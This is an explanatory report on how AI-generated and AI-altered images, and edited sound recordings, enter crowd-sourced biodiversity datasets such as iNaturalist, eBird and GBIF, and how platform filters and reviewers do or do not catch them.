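# Protecting crowd-sourced scientific datasets from AI-generated and AI-altered media

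## Observation records and how they become scientific data

Biodiversity platforms are websites and phone apps where volunteers report the plants, animals and fungi they find. Each report is an observation record, a claim that a named organism was at a certain place and time, usually with a photograph or sound recording as evidence. Biologists use the records to map where species live and how those ranges change, and some of the data appear in environmental impact statements. Research now relies heavily on these volunteers. *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, by Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, estimates that volunteer platforms supplied 80% or more of recent additions to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international pool of species records.

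Generative AI has made the evidence easier to fake. A generated image is made wholly or mostly by an AI model, from a written request or another picture. An AI-altered image is a real photograph in which an AI tool has added, removed or redrawn detail, sometimes only because the contributor wanted a clearer picture. A dataset is contaminated when it holds such media and people treat them as real evidence. The amount of harm depends on what a record contains, who checks it and where it goes afterwards.

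### One photograph, from upload to study

iNaturalist's *A Community for Naturalists*, the homepage of a platform for all kinds of organism, displays a sample record. The user tiwane photographed an emerald glass frog in Sarapiquí, Costa Rica, at 8:38 in the evening on 25 March 2023. A basic record needs little more than that: a person, a picture, a name, a place and a date.

All the information in a record comes from the contributor's side. The app immediately suggests a name using a species classifier (a model that identifies the organism in an image), and the contributor can accept it or enter another. The phone often fills in the date and coordinates, but contributors can also set them by hand. Callaghan and colleagues mention that some people deliberately give a vague location because they have forgotten the exact spot or don't want to reveal it. The location in a record is therefore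 the contributor's own statement, and iNaturalist cannot measure it independently.

Other users then look at the photograph and add their own identifications. Anyone can do this, and an expert's identification counts no more than a beginner's. Once a record has a date and place, and more than two-thirds of its identifications (at least two) agree, iNaturalist labels it research grade. It labels records casual if they lack a date or place, or if they show captive animals or garden plants.

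Every week iNaturalist exports to GBIF the research-grade records that carry one of three open licences. iNaturalist (2026) gave the same two conditions for the archive it produced in April 2026. New accounts start with one of these licences, so a contributor who never changes the settings will have records in GBIF soon after the identifiers agree, perhaps without knowing it.

GBIF gets all its observations from others. Infra Finder's *GBIF.org*, a directory entry from March 2026, describes a network of more than 2,600 institutions that use common formats to publish data from museum specimens, field surveys, DNA samples and volunteers. *A global, taxon-stratified, high-resolution sampling-effort dataset* (2026) drew on about 3 billion GBIF records to map how much recording has been done in each part of the world. A scientist can download the record of the frog from Sarapiquí and work with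 it alongside the record of a pressed plant from a museum drawer.

Researchers mostly use the name, date and coordinates from an iNaturalist record, according to Callaghan and colleagues. UF/IFAS's *Science by the millions* (2025), a University of Florida account of how researchers use the platform, found that they use it mainly to map and model species' ranges. They can draw a range map without opening the photographs, so they are unlikely to notice a problem that identifiers missed when looking at them. A growing number of studies use the photographs themselves to examine behaviour, colour and habitat. In those studies, an AI tool that has redrawn an animal's markings could spoil the result even if the name, date and place are correct.

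Two features of this route make later checking harder. First, records keep changing. Identifiers may correct a name years after the upload, and the next weekly export passes the correction to GBIF, but a scientist who downloaded the data before then still has the old version. Callaghan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to record the download date. Second, iNaturalist hides the exact location of species that poachers or crowds might harm. It publishes a random point within a grid cell that covers roughly 500 square kilometres at the equator, and sends that point to GBIF. An outsider then has little chance of judging whether the background of the photograph fits the location. These species are often rare, so one false record can matter a good deal.

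### The main platforms

iNaturalist began in 2008 and has been an independent non-profit organisation since 2023. In October 2026 its homepage counted more than 300 million observations of over 550,000 species, and more than 7,000 scientific papers that cite its data. iNaturalist (2026) reported in January that over 4 million accounts had added at least one verifiable observation. Ryan, in *The Creatures Born From Code*, a 2026 article on faked wildlife records, put the number of images at about 500 million. The volume of data has grown by an average of 50% a year over the past decade, according to Callaghan and colleagues.

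eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology in New York State has run since 2002, takes only birds and works differently. A contributor submits a checklist of the species seen on one outing. Automated filters flag unlikely entries, and reviewers, who are regional experts, decide whether to accept them. The platform passed 2 billion observations in June 2025, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026). eBird also shares data through GBIF, where Imani, Audette and colleagues (2025), in *EOD*, the catalogue entry for the eBird Observation Dataset, list government agencies and land managers among the users of eBird data.

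Photographs and sounds are optional on eBird. Any that contributors attach go into the Macaulay Library, the Cornell Lab's media archive, which held more than 81 million photographs in December 2025, according to All About Birds' *Macaulay Library’s Best Bird Photos 2026* (2025). Birders added 15.7 million photographs in 2025. Even if every photograph in the archive belonged to a different observation, only about 4% of eBird's observations would have one, so the great majority rely on the observer's report. A faked photograph can do the most damage on eBird when the bird is surprising enough for a reviewer to want evidence, whereas on iNaturalist identifications are normally based on the picture.

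According to eBird's upload instructions, a photograph enters the Macaulay Library's archive as soon as the contributor adds it to a checklist, so it is archived before anyone reviews it. Media in the archive help to build Merlin, the Cornell Lab's bird identification app.

WikiAves is a Brazilian platform for bird records. *Stronger together*, by Forti, Passetti and colleagues, compared five platforms' records up to 2023 for 218 bird species found only in the Atlantic Forest. At the time of the analysis, WikiAves had 45,441 observers, over 4.3 million photographs and 262,729 sound recordings. Volunteer moderators approve each observation before it appears on the site. Locations are precise only to the municipality, and the data do not go to GBIF.

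A false record on WikiAves can end up in a scientific dataset. Forti and colleagues used data-collection software to copy records from the website, which supplied almost 40% of the 1.26 million observations in their study. Of the 731 municipalities with records on only one of the four platforms they mapped, three-quarters (roughly 550) had them on WikiAves. For those municipalities, researchers have no records from the other three platforms to compare.

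These platforms are all exposed to faked photographs because they accept contributors' own media. On the website Zooniverse, by contrast, research teams supply the pictures, for example from telescopes or automatic wildlife cameras, and volunteers label them. A careless or hostile volunteer there can attach a wrong label but cannot add a photograph.

Some projects outside wildlife recording also collect pictures from the public. Ryan mentions CitClops, which asks people to photograph seawater and has used AI to look for early signs of algal blooms. A convincing fake picture of green water would presumably be easier to generate than one of a beetle. However, every faked image Ryan describes is of an animal, so his cases don't show whether projects on water, weather or the night sky have had the same problem.

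### A right name and a real encounter

The frosted phoenix, a New Zealand moth once thought extinct, had gone unreported for decades until a tourist came across one by accident. iNaturalist now features the sighting among the successes on its homepage. The record was correct only if the moth in the picture was a frosted phoenix and the tourist had really seen it in New Zealand on the date given. Identifiers could test the first claim by comparing the wings with older material. But if someone had uploaded an old photograph of a frosted phoenix with a new date, every identifier could have named the species correctly, and biologists would have wrongly concluded that it survives.

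The same split can arise without dishonesty. If a birdwatcher adds last month's photograph to today's checklist, the bird is real and correctly named, but the record places it at a location on a day when it may have been absent. eBird warns contributors about this error because it skews the data for research and conservation. It also forbids them to illustrate a sighting with a picture of a similar bird or with somebody else's picture.

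When iNaturalist's users review a photograph, they mostly check whether the species is identified correctly. Callaghan and colleagues cite an accuracy experiment by iNaturalist in which 1% of research-grade records had a wrong identification and 8% an uncertain one. The experiment measured only identification, so a picture of a robin copied from the internet and labelled "robin" would have counted as correct. It therefore does not estimate how many records report encounters that never took place.

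Generated and AI-altered images tend to introduce different errors into a record. A generated picture of a well-known species may show every visible feature correctly, so that identifiers agree on the name even though there was no animal and no encounter. An AI-altered photograph usually comes from a real encounter at the recorded place and time, but if the software has changed a bird's plumage or beak, identifiers who trust those features may name the wrong species. A defence that works against one of these problems may do nothing about the other.

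A photograph is also weaker evidence than a preserved specimen, such as a pinned insect or a pressed plant. Later researchers can turn a specimen over, measure it, dissect it or take DNA from it to examine features the collector never considered. A photograph shows only what the camera captured from one side and in one light. A specimen also proves that an organism existed, but not where it came from, because that information is on the label. As a user pointed out in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, even a plant in a herbarium, a collection of dried specimens, can carry a false date or location.

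### Frauds before AI

People faked natural history records long before they could generate pictures. In the early 1700s, the London chemist James Petiver described a yellow butterfly with a blue moon on each wing, a gift from his friend William Charlton. Ryan recounts that Carl Linnaeus, the founder of modern biological classification, included the Charlton brimstone in a 1763 book. The specimen stayed in the British Museum until the Danish entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius inspected it and saw that somebody had painted the moons onto a common brimstone. It is still unclear whether the painter meant it as a deception or a joke. In the terms used above, the name was false because no such species existed. Fabricius could show this decades later because he had the butterfly itself, and a photograph of the same wings might not have revealed the paint.

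In the Hastings Rarities fraud of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, someone passed off genuine bird specimens as having been collected in Britain, and many of them would have been the first of their species in the country. Careful examination of the skins would have confirmed the species without revealing the false location. In the 1940s, a botanist planted rare plants on the Scottish island of Rum to support his own theories. A visitor could have found and photographed them in good faith, but the record would have wrongly implied that they had arrived naturally. This is why the encounter in an observation record has to mean an encounter with a wild organism.

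The forum user who raised these two cases in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* noted that both took decades to prove. The same user took some comfort from them, because fraud is old, science has survived it, and fakes are easier to identify today. The first two points are fair, but the third is doubtful for a well-made picture of an ordinary species. Obvious jokes are easy to remove, and the Atlas of Living Australia, which pools that country's biodiversity data, told Ryan that it had filtered out unicorns and tyrannosaurs. The older forgers also needed real material, whether a butterfly and a steady hand, a supply of foreign bird skins, or live plants and a boat. Someone with an image generator needs none of these. The famous cases are also only the ones that somebody exposed, so they don't show how many false labels remain in collections.

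## How generated and AI-altered images enter the record

Alexander Lees, a bird specialist at Manchester Metropolitan University, told Ryan that people who touch up real photographs are likely a much bigger source of AI images on biodiversity platforms than people who pass off wholly generated pictures as records. Lees and colleagues, some of them staff at iNaturalist and the Macaulay Library, discussed both problems in *Citizen science platforms must mitigate against the threat of generative AI*, a commentary published in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July 2026. Its main example began with a request to make a photograph look better.

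### Images generated from a written request

In the simplest case, someone types a description into an image generator and uploads the resulting picture with a date and place. The model generates everything in the picture, including the background, without a source photograph.

In 2024, AI image generation worked badly for anyone who wanted a particular bird species. *AI生成画像は野鳥観察を変えてしまうのか？* (Menzie, 2026), the Japanese translation of a July 2024 article, describes several attempts using Photoshop. A request for finches feeding on sunflowers in the rain produced a plausible flock, but the birds matched no real species, one was a shapeless lump, and another had a leg bent in an impossible direction. A request for a Sharp-tailed Sandpiper at Titchwell, an English nature reserve, produced a realistic scene, but both the species and the location were wrong.

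For the 2026 commentary, Lees and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 for an image of a male Red-winged Blackbird. They specified the direction the bird faced, the lichen on its branch and a 500 mm telephoto lens used from 100 metres away. They judged the result convincing, according to the caption that eBird reprints in its media policy. The only fault they mention is that the tail seems to have fewer than the usual 12 feathers, which few people would think to count.

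In November 2025, word spread among birdwatchers on social media of a willow tit in northeast Scotland, where the species is extremely rare. The picture, on a Scottish birding site, was AI-generated and showed the bird at a feeder. Lees noticed that the bird's feet and beak were deformed, and told Ryan that the image was almost good enough to fool some ornithologists.

iNaturalist has had at least two generated mantises. Kris Anderson, an independent mantis specialist who has made more than 26,000 identifications on the platform, wrote about the first in March 2026. His article, *Synthetic Species* (2026), asks the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature, which sets the rules for naming animals, to ban AI-generated images from taxonomy. In July Anderson (2026), in *Synthetic Species in Practice*, described a second and much more plausible fake. The first had obvious anatomical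 impossibilities. The second looked like a dead leaf mantis, and the user claimed to have found it in a Malaysian forest. Anderson grew suspicious because he had never seen that head shape, those antennae or that body pattern. The image is no longer on iNaturalist.

Anderson published both articles in *Soothsayer: Journal of Mantodea Research*, and iNaturalist users criticised him for it in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*. One called the first article an opinion piece presented as research. Another looked through several volumes and found that Anderson had written most of the contents, but still thought he raised worthwhile points. The criticism is fair, and the articles shouldn't be treated as independently reviewed research, but his observation that someone put generated mantises on iNaturalist still stands. Two pictures aren't enough to support his further claim that the second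 fake demonstrates how fast the tools are improving. Different people may have made them with different software, and the first may have been a careless attempt.

People who upload such pictures aren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. An iNaturalist staff member explained in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* that contributors often failed to photograph the organism and feel they should post a picture of what they think they saw. The staff member conceded that the site's upload process and grading system encourage this a bit. eBird describes the same habit and asks for a written description or a field sketch instead. Other contributors copy a picture from the internet without realising that a model made it. This is an easy mistake to make, as eBird describes social media "photography" accounts full of realistic birds that don't exist.

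### New images made from a real photograph

A generator can also turn a photograph into a new picture of what looks like the same scene. eBird's policy includes an example in which a photograph of a Puerto Rican Woodpecker came with a generated image meant to show the same bird more clearly. The generated image changed the plumage, posture and habitat. The photograph was good evidence on its own, so the contributor gained nothing by adding the second picture. A curator can compare the two images in this case, but not when a contributor uploads only the generated one.

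A user tried this route deliberately in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum. The user gave Gemini a close-up photograph of a moth and a slightly out-of-focus one of an ant-mimicking jumping spider, and asked in a single sentence for a new image based on each. Gemini produced new pictures rather than copies, and the spider image had realistic blur and sensor noise, the grain that a camera adds in poor light. Another participant, who used to spot fakes because they looked too good to be genuine, could no longer rely on that clue. The first user also pointed out that a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online, wouldn't find the originals.

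The experiment was small, and everyone who looked at the pictures knew that two of them were fake. It shows that Gemini can imitate a mediocre photograph, but it does not measure how often identifiers would accept such a fake as real.

Image models can also get anatomy wrong when they work from real photographs. APPSO's *10亿Token开源万只假鸟，AI伪科普正在“污染”下一代的常识* (2026) reported that a developer used AI to redraw 11,064 bird species as stickers for a birdwatching app. The developer's scripts collected photographs from iNaturalist and Wikimedia Commons, arranged them in grids of nine and gave the grids to an image model. When an obscure species lacked good photographs, the scripts pieced together partial ones. In the developer's own tests, the model painted red and blue-green irises black, fused toes into a lump and gave hummingbirds the long legs of a sparrow. Nobody submitted the stickers as observation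 records, but a contributor who asks a model to redraw one blurry photograph gives it even less to work from.

Images made this way are hard to classify because the encounter may be real. The date and place recorded for the woodpecker could be correct even though a model generated every pixel of the second picture.

### Photographs that a chatbot or upscaler has "improved"

For their main demonstration, Lees and colleagues used a Macaulay Library photograph of an Epaulet Oriole, a black bird with yellow shoulders that lives in South American rainforest. David Theobald had taken the photograph in Amazonian Brazil. They gave it to Gemini 3 with the request "make this look better", and Gemini returned an image with a flare of red on the wing. They thought the altered bird was an almost perfect match for a male Red-winged Blackbird, which is black with red shoulders but belongs to a different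 genus.

According to the caption that eBird reprints, the altered image "would be expected to fool" both expert ornithologists and species classifiers. This is an expectation, not a test result. Testing it would mean mixing the image with genuine photographs, showing them to experts who didn't know that any were fake, and running the same set through a classifier. The expectation is still reasonable, since someone identifying a black bird with red shoulders has little reason to think of an oriole.

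The same thing happened with a real record on iNaturalist. According to *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), an article from the Chinese science outlet 果壳 (Guokr), a user uploaded a photograph of what appeared to be a Red-winged Blackbird, which would have been the first record of the species in Brazil. When staff checked again, they found that it was an Epaulet Oriole, a common bird there, and that the user had processed the photograph with Google AI. iNaturalist then hid the image.

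Press reports tend to conflate the two cases. The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there* and Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* both attribute the "look better" request to the photographer behind the real record. Digital Camera World's *Wildlife photographers' "obsession" with image quality could be detrimental to birding research* quotes that person's request as "improve this photo". Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography* reports that the researchers recreated the oriole edit themselves. So it's unclear exactly what the real contributor typed. The demonstration is useful because anyone can compare the original with the result. The iNaturalist record is better evidence that the problem occurs in ordinary use, but neither case shows how often it happens.

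AI software can turn an oriole into a blackbird because it produces a whole new image from the photograph and the request, drawing on the pictures in its training data, 果壳 explains. It doesn't first identify the bird and then fill in what is missing. Red-winged Blackbirds are abundant in the United States and Canada, unafraid of people and strikingly coloured, so there are a great many photographs of them. Pictures of Epaulet Orioles, which live in lowland forest in the Amazon and around the Guiana Highlands, are much scarcer. An AI researcher told 果壳 that captions in training data are also more likely to be vague ("birds foraging") than to name the species or the place. This leaves the model with little information about which black bird belongs in Brazil.

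According to 果壳, the commentary suggests the same possible explanation. It is plausible but still a guess. A better test would be to run the same request on photographs of many rarely photographed species and count how often the result drifts towards a common lookalike.

The oriole edit was easier to notice because it produced a bird that would not be expected in Brazil. Many edits will leave the species looking ordinary. eBird gives the example of a Grasshopper Sparrow photograph processed with an AI enhancement tool. The original showed food in the bird's bill. The tool removed the food, drew a false lower bill in its place and added a dark stripe beside the throat, which many sparrows have but Grasshopper Sparrows don't. eBird says its curators could find this kind of edit very hard to detect. The edit also removed evidence of behaviour, since a researcher studying what sparrows eat would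 no longer see the food.

The 果壳 article describes some edits its writer tried at home. One photograph showed a Black Kite from behind, carrying a fish, with its head hidden by the angle. When asked to make the photograph clearer, two AI tools each invented a head. The added heads made the bird appear to be seen from below, but its wings still had the pattern of its back and lacked the white patches found on the underside of a Black Kite's wings. In another photograph, the eye of a bulbul, a small songbird, was hard to see. One tool gave it a yellow iris and another a red one, although the species has dark brown eyes. When the writer named the species in the request, the eye improved, but the tool extended the red patch under the tail down to the legs. Better instructions may therefore reduce such errors but not eliminate them. The article doesn't name the tools, and a handful of edits isn't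 enough to estimate their usual error rate.

Upscalers, which enlarge a small picture and fill in the extra pixels, can cause similar problems without a written prompt. In another of eBird's examples, an upscaler turned the feathers of a Large Ground-Finch into something like brushwork. In a photo of a Black-chested Mountain Tanager, tools that sharpen a picture or remove its grain added false detail to the bird's feathers, its beak and the branch it sat on. eBird warns that AI noise removal is likely to introduce fake detail even at default settings.

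Contributors often have no way of knowing whether an editing app has adjusted their photograph or regenerated it. Digital Camera World points out that some apps regenerate the whole picture, that apps don't always make this clear, and that many don't let users turn the AI features off. A regenerated picture usually looks like a cleaner version of the original, and beginners, who most need help with identification, are unlikely to notice a misplaced stripe on a bird they can't yet name.

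iNaturalist writes that people often join without knowing that their photographs are treated as scientific evidence, and that edits which are normal among photographers may be unacceptable there. Some contributors have other reasons for editing, such as protecting privacy. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, one user had blurred a stranger's face with a clean-up tool, and another picture showed an insect on a sheet of personal information.

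Tony Iwane of iNaturalist, a co-author of the commentary, told the press that most cases were unlikely to be malicious, the Irish Examiner reported. He is well placed to judge the cases that staff notice, but these would seldom include a careful forger's work, so his impression is less informative about deliberate fraud.

### Processing inside the phone

A photograph may contain generated detail even if its contributor never opened an editing app. Up to 30x zoom, Google's Pixel 11 Pro takes a burst of photographs and uses the small movements of the user's hand to gather more detail than one frame could hold. That detail comes largely from light that reached the sensor. Beyond 30x, and up to 120x, the phone uses generative AI to rebuild the distant image with new pixels, according to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, so some of the detail is generated.

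Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* (2026) explains that the previous model used a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, which ran on the phone. The software starts from the shapes and colours in the blurry picture and fills in details that "the camera sensor couldn't physically capture". The examples include an egret and a deer. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* recommends the feature for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, which are roughly what an iNaturalist contributor would photograph.

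Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) treated the phone's diffusion model as a significant break with earlier phone photography. In an early 100x sample, it found a passenger jet with very thin wings and an engine that wasn't attached to its wing. A wrong wing bar on a bird would be much harder to notice. Google doesn't apply the model to people, whose faces get more traditional processing, but it does apply it to birds such as egrets.

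It's less clear how many owners know their zoom works this way. In *AI edited vs AI generated images*, another discussion on iNaturalist's forum, a Pixel 10 user complained that the phone altered photographs by default, adding meaningless text to some, and that the feature had to be removed manually. This is one person's account, and the user didn't name the feature.

A participant in the same discussion suspects that automatic processing on Samsung phones adds stripes to lizards in photographs without the users' knowledge. This participant mainly identifies anoles, a group of small lizards, in the United States, and knows about five species well. Some recent photographs show animals that resemble anoles but have stripes down the body where there should be none, and they don't match the other lizards in the area either. The photographs were all blurry or taken from a distance, and all came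 from recent Samsung Galaxy phones, generally the S23 or later.

Samsung documents something similar for photos of the moon. Since the Galaxy S21, a camera function called Scene Optimiser has been able to recognise the moon. Samsung says the phone then combines more than 10 frames and uses a deep learning model to enhance the moon's details, unless the user switches the function off. This makes the identifier's suspicion more credible, but Samsung's account doesn't cover animals. The evidence about the striped lizards is still anecdotal, because the identifier doesn't own a Galaxy and has only noticed a pattern among phones that are very common anyway. Someone could test the suspicion by photographing the same anole from the same distance with Scene Optimiser on, with it off, and with another make of phone.

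If the suspicion is right, this case would matter more than one edited photograph of an oriole. A contributor who uses a chatbot makes one bad picture at a time, but a default setting could add the same false marking to photographs from thousands of honest people. Several observers would then seem to confirm each other's records. Asking contributors not to edit their pictures wouldn't prevent this, since the setting makes the change without them.

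Users disagree about where to draw the line. One participant in *AI edited vs AI generated images* argued that every digital photograph already contains some AI editing, since a camera has to interpret what its sensor records. Others replied that older processing follows fixed rules and rarely adds structures that weren't there. Averaging several frames to reduce noise is different from generating a feather that none of the frames shows. The second view seems more useful for judging evidence, though a contributor looking at the finished picture can't easily tell which kind of processing the phone used. Because photographers have little or no control over automatic phone enhancements, iNaturalist generally accepts them unless they have clearly made the evidence inaccurate.

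### Sound recordings

Editing can distort sound recordings in much the same ways as images. Software that removes background noise may misclassify part of a bird's call as noise and remove that too. eBird rejects noise reduction of any kind, with or without AI, because it can change or erase the qualities that distinguish one species' call from another's. Heavy noise reduction often leaves an unnaturally white background with odd blips in a spectrogram, a picture of the recording's pitches over time. A contributor who only listens to the recording may think the cleaner version is better evidence. iNaturalist, however, accepts filters that isolate a sound, so a birdwatcher who uses both platforms could follow its policy and break eBird's.

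Phones can also alter sound during recording. Samsung's *Galaxy S25 FE, S25, S25+, S25 Edge, or S25 Ultra camera features* describes a "Zoom-in mic" that makes sounds louder as the user zooms in on a video, and which should be on by default. Google's *Change your Camera app settings* describes a Pixel equivalent that boosts the target and reduces other noise, but the user has to turn it on. Both features would affect a contributor who films a singing bird and uploads the soundtrack. Neither company describes its feature as generating new sound, but both features could make a distant bird seem closer or weaken the other voices around it.

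Recordings can also be wholly generated. iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image* covers sounds as well as pictures. But eBird's examples of bad audio are all of filtering and noise reduction, and the well-known cases of AI contamination all involve images. This may be because few people fake songs or because faked songs are rarely noticed.

### What the counts mean

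Lees and colleagues found several hundred suspect images across the Macaulay Library, iNaturalist and WikiAves, according to The Next Web. Separately, as of July 2026, iNaturalist users had marked about 1,400 of the site's 610 million images as suspected AI, including roughly 600 as fully generated. That is 2.3 marked images per million, with about one per million marked as fully generated.

The rate of 2.3 per million covers only marked images, so it doesn't measure the share of iNaturalist's images that AI has made or altered. Nobody has searched all 610 million, and the total includes many pictures from before anyone could generate a convincing animal. iNaturalist added the marks only in October 2025, and some users still don't know about them. People are also more likely to notice a clumsy fake, or one of a species far outside its range, than a competent fake of a common moth. Hawking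 (2026), in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*, quotes the commentary's concession that "some or even many such images may go undetected".

The true number is therefore probably higher, but 1,400 isn't a strict minimum. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, someone who appears to be on staff suspected that some of the AI flags were wrong. Users can flag a real photograph because the animal looks odd or the lighting is strange. Another user opened a flag at random and found an isopod, a relative of the woodlouse, whose only suspicious feature was its irregular segments. If half of the 1,400 flags were wrong, users would have correctly flagged 700 AI images and missed an unknown number of others. Nobody has published an error rate for the flags, so this calculation is only an illustration.

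Press reports also describe the problem as growing. Hawking writes that AI images are appearing more and more often on the big databases. This is likely, given how widely the tools have spread, but a single total from July 2026 can't show a trend. Lees told the press that a huge volume of wildlife photographs are now AI-generated, but that remark was about Facebook, where nobody has to supply a date and place.

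iNaturalist's staff think that an older problem is still much larger. The same reply in *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* said that flags for copyright infringement dwarf those for AI, because it is still much easier to steal an image than to generate one. A user then counted 422 pages of copyright flags against 12 pages of AI flags, a ratio of about 35 to 1. In *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, a staff member argued that the two kinds of upload are quite similar, since neither picture comes from the claimed encounter with that organism.

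That argument holds for a range map, where a stolen photograph of a jaguar and a generated image of one add the same false point. The user who counted the pages objected that a stolen photograph at least shows a real organism, which matters to anyone who studies the picture itself. The ratio of flags may also exaggerate the gap, because a reverse image search can expose a stolen photograph by finding the original, but a newly generated picture has no original to find. The staff member acknowledged that these searches miss many stolen photographs too, so both totals are too low by unknown amounts. Stolen photographs probably outnumber generated images on iNaturalist, but the flags can't show by how much.

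## Filters on place, date and number, and the reviewers behind them

eBird's first check treats stolen, generated and genuine pictures alike, because it doesn't involve the picture at all. Software only compares the species, count, place and date on a checklist with what local experts expect. If an entry fits, the contributor's word is enough.

### From checklist to public record

An eBird filter is essentially a table with a row for each species and a column for each part of the year. Each cell gives the highest count that anyone should normally report on one checklist in that region. In eBird's example filter, for Lubbock County, Texas, the limit for Chihuahuan Ravens is 10, so a count of 11 is flagged. The limit for Horned Larks in June is 50. Barn Swallows have a limit of zero from November to February, so a single one in January triggers a flag, and Common Ravens have a limit of zero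 all year. The table can therefore flag a rare species, a bird out of season or an improbably large flock.

Volunteers who know the local birds set the limits and, in some regions, update them every week. eBird's *Maine's Filters* describes nine regional filters and a tenth for the whole state. In Vermont, each filter covers a county or a group of counties, according to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*. Volunteers sometimes tighten the limits for mass events such as the Great Backyard Bird Count, when many beginners report the uncommon Red-headed Woodpecker after seeing the common Red-bellied Woodpecker.

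Even a county can be too large an area for a single filter. Bicknell's Thrush lives at high elevations, but Vermont's filters currently apply the same limit on a mountain and in a nearby valley. The state's reviewers hope one day to have a filter that accepts the bird on the mountain and flags it in the valley.

When an entry exceeds the filter's limit, the app asks for details before the contributor can submit the checklist. The entry then waits in a regional queue, out of public view, while the rest of the checklist becomes public. In *The eBird process and ecosystem*, Viswanathan (2024) charts the two routes for birdwatchers in India. Unflagged entries go straight from the filter into the public data, and flagged entries are added only if a reviewer confirms them.

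Reviewers want to know what the contributor saw or heard, how they ruled out similar species and, for a large flock, how they counted it. Photographs and recordings help, but a good description may be enough. eBird's model description of a Golden Tanager is a single phrase about its colours and bill, but a comment such as "seen well" is not enough. Reviewers can also confirm a record because many people have already seen the bird, because the filter was too strict, or because they know the contributor to be reliable. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies admits that the last reason sometimes causes arguments.

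If the evidence is insufficient, the reviewer usually sends a standard email asking for more. In Vermont, a record automatically becomes "unconfirmed" if the contributor doesn't reply within 14 days. The record stays in the contributor's own lists but doesn't appear on public maps or in public data. Better documentation can still reverse the decision.

A record that passes the filter can still be questioned later. Whenever volunteers update a filter, eBird runs all the region's old records through it again, so a contributor may get a question about a bird they reported years ago. Users who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year can also report a photograph that shows the wrong species, which sends the record to a reviewer. eBird uses a separate system to label AI-made media.

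In 2018 eBird had more than 1,300 volunteer reviewers. Since the platform began, reviewers had spent more than 190,000 hours checking almost 23 million observations, or about 30 seconds on each. Those made up under 5% of the half-billion observations eBird then held. *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, an audit of eBird posted in 2026 by Streby and three anonymous colleagues, quotes Steve Kelling of the Cornell Lab as saying that 94% of submissions fit the filters, which leaves a similar share, 6%, for reviewers. If that share still holds, eBird's 2 billion observations include about 120 million flagged ones. In a 2018 abstract, Kelling explained that reviewers also build and manage the filters, so they largely decide which observations are flagged.

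### What the filter does with a generated image

If someone uploads a generated picture of a Northern Cardinal and claims that the bird visited a feeder in Vermont this morning, the record becomes public at once, because one cardinal is well within the filter's limit for that place and date. This would happen whatever the quality of the picture, or without one. A careful forger might even leave the picture out, because other users could find faults in it.

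A sensible eBird filter for the Amazon would set a limit of zero for Red-winged Blackbirds and flag any record of one, however good the picture. But the filter checks the species name on the checklist, not the picture. If a contributor used an AI tool to enhance a photo of an Epaulet Oriole, and the tool made the bird look like a Red-winged Blackbird, the record would still pass if the contributor entered it as an Epaulet Oriole. The false picture would then go into the Macaulay Library labelled as an oriole.

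Honest mistakes get through in the same way. Streby and colleagues cite a 2022 study of two flycatchers that are unusually hard to tell apart. In some circumstances, up to 71.4% of the photographs disproved the records they accompanied. That is an extreme case, but a photograph can contradict its own record for years if the named species passes the filter.

Once the filter has flagged a record, the picture matters much more. eBird tells contributors that reviewers weigh the evidence against the rarity of the bird, and that for an exceptionally rare one only a diagnostic photograph or recording may be enough. This was sensible when such a photograph was hard to get without the bird, but a dishonest observer may now be able to produce one with an image generator. An honest observer who had no camera may still have the record rejected. eBird also says that a well-documented record can take a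 few seconds to review, and that reviewers may give priority to records with photographs. A convincing fake could therefore speed up the review as well as make acceptance more likely.

eBird recognises this danger in its media policy, where it uses a generated Painted Bunting as an example. It treats a rarity record that relies on such an image as falsified. That rule deters people who fear losing their accounts, but it can only apply after someone has recognised the fake.

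Even genuine evidence can mislead a careful reviewer. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies gives the example of a birdwatcher who reports an Eastern Wood-Pewee in March, far too early in the year, with a short recording. The bird is actually a starling imitating a pewee, but the recording sounds like a pewee, so the reviewer approves it. A generated recording could be approved for the same reason.

eBird sends out alerts about rare birds before anyone has reviewed the records, so other birdwatchers may go and look, which can give reviewers evidence beyond the picture. This is probably the best protection against a faked rarity, because it tests whether the bird was there. It works badly for a bird at a private feeder, or one that reportedly stayed for five minutes, and failing to find a bird doesn't prove that it was never there. Nobody knows how often eBird's reviewers would accept a generated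 picture. Someone could find out by giving them a mixture of real and generated pictures of rare birds, with their consent and outside the live database.

### iNaturalist's geomodel and GBIF's flags

iNaturalist has no equivalent barrier. Its geomodel is a machine-learning model, trained on the platform's own records, that predicts where each species is likely to live. iNaturalist mainly uses it to improve the names that the app suggests. If two moths look alike and only one lives nearby, the app can favour the local one. The geomodel sets no maximum count, and an unexpected location doesn't by itself stop a record from reaching research grade.

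The geomodel would therefore do even less than an eBird filter to guard against a generated image. A generated picture of a common local moth fits the prediction, so the geomodel would not steer the contributor away from that name. The geomodel should have made the app less likely to suggest Red-winged Blackbird for the altered oriole in Brazil, but contributors can enter any name.

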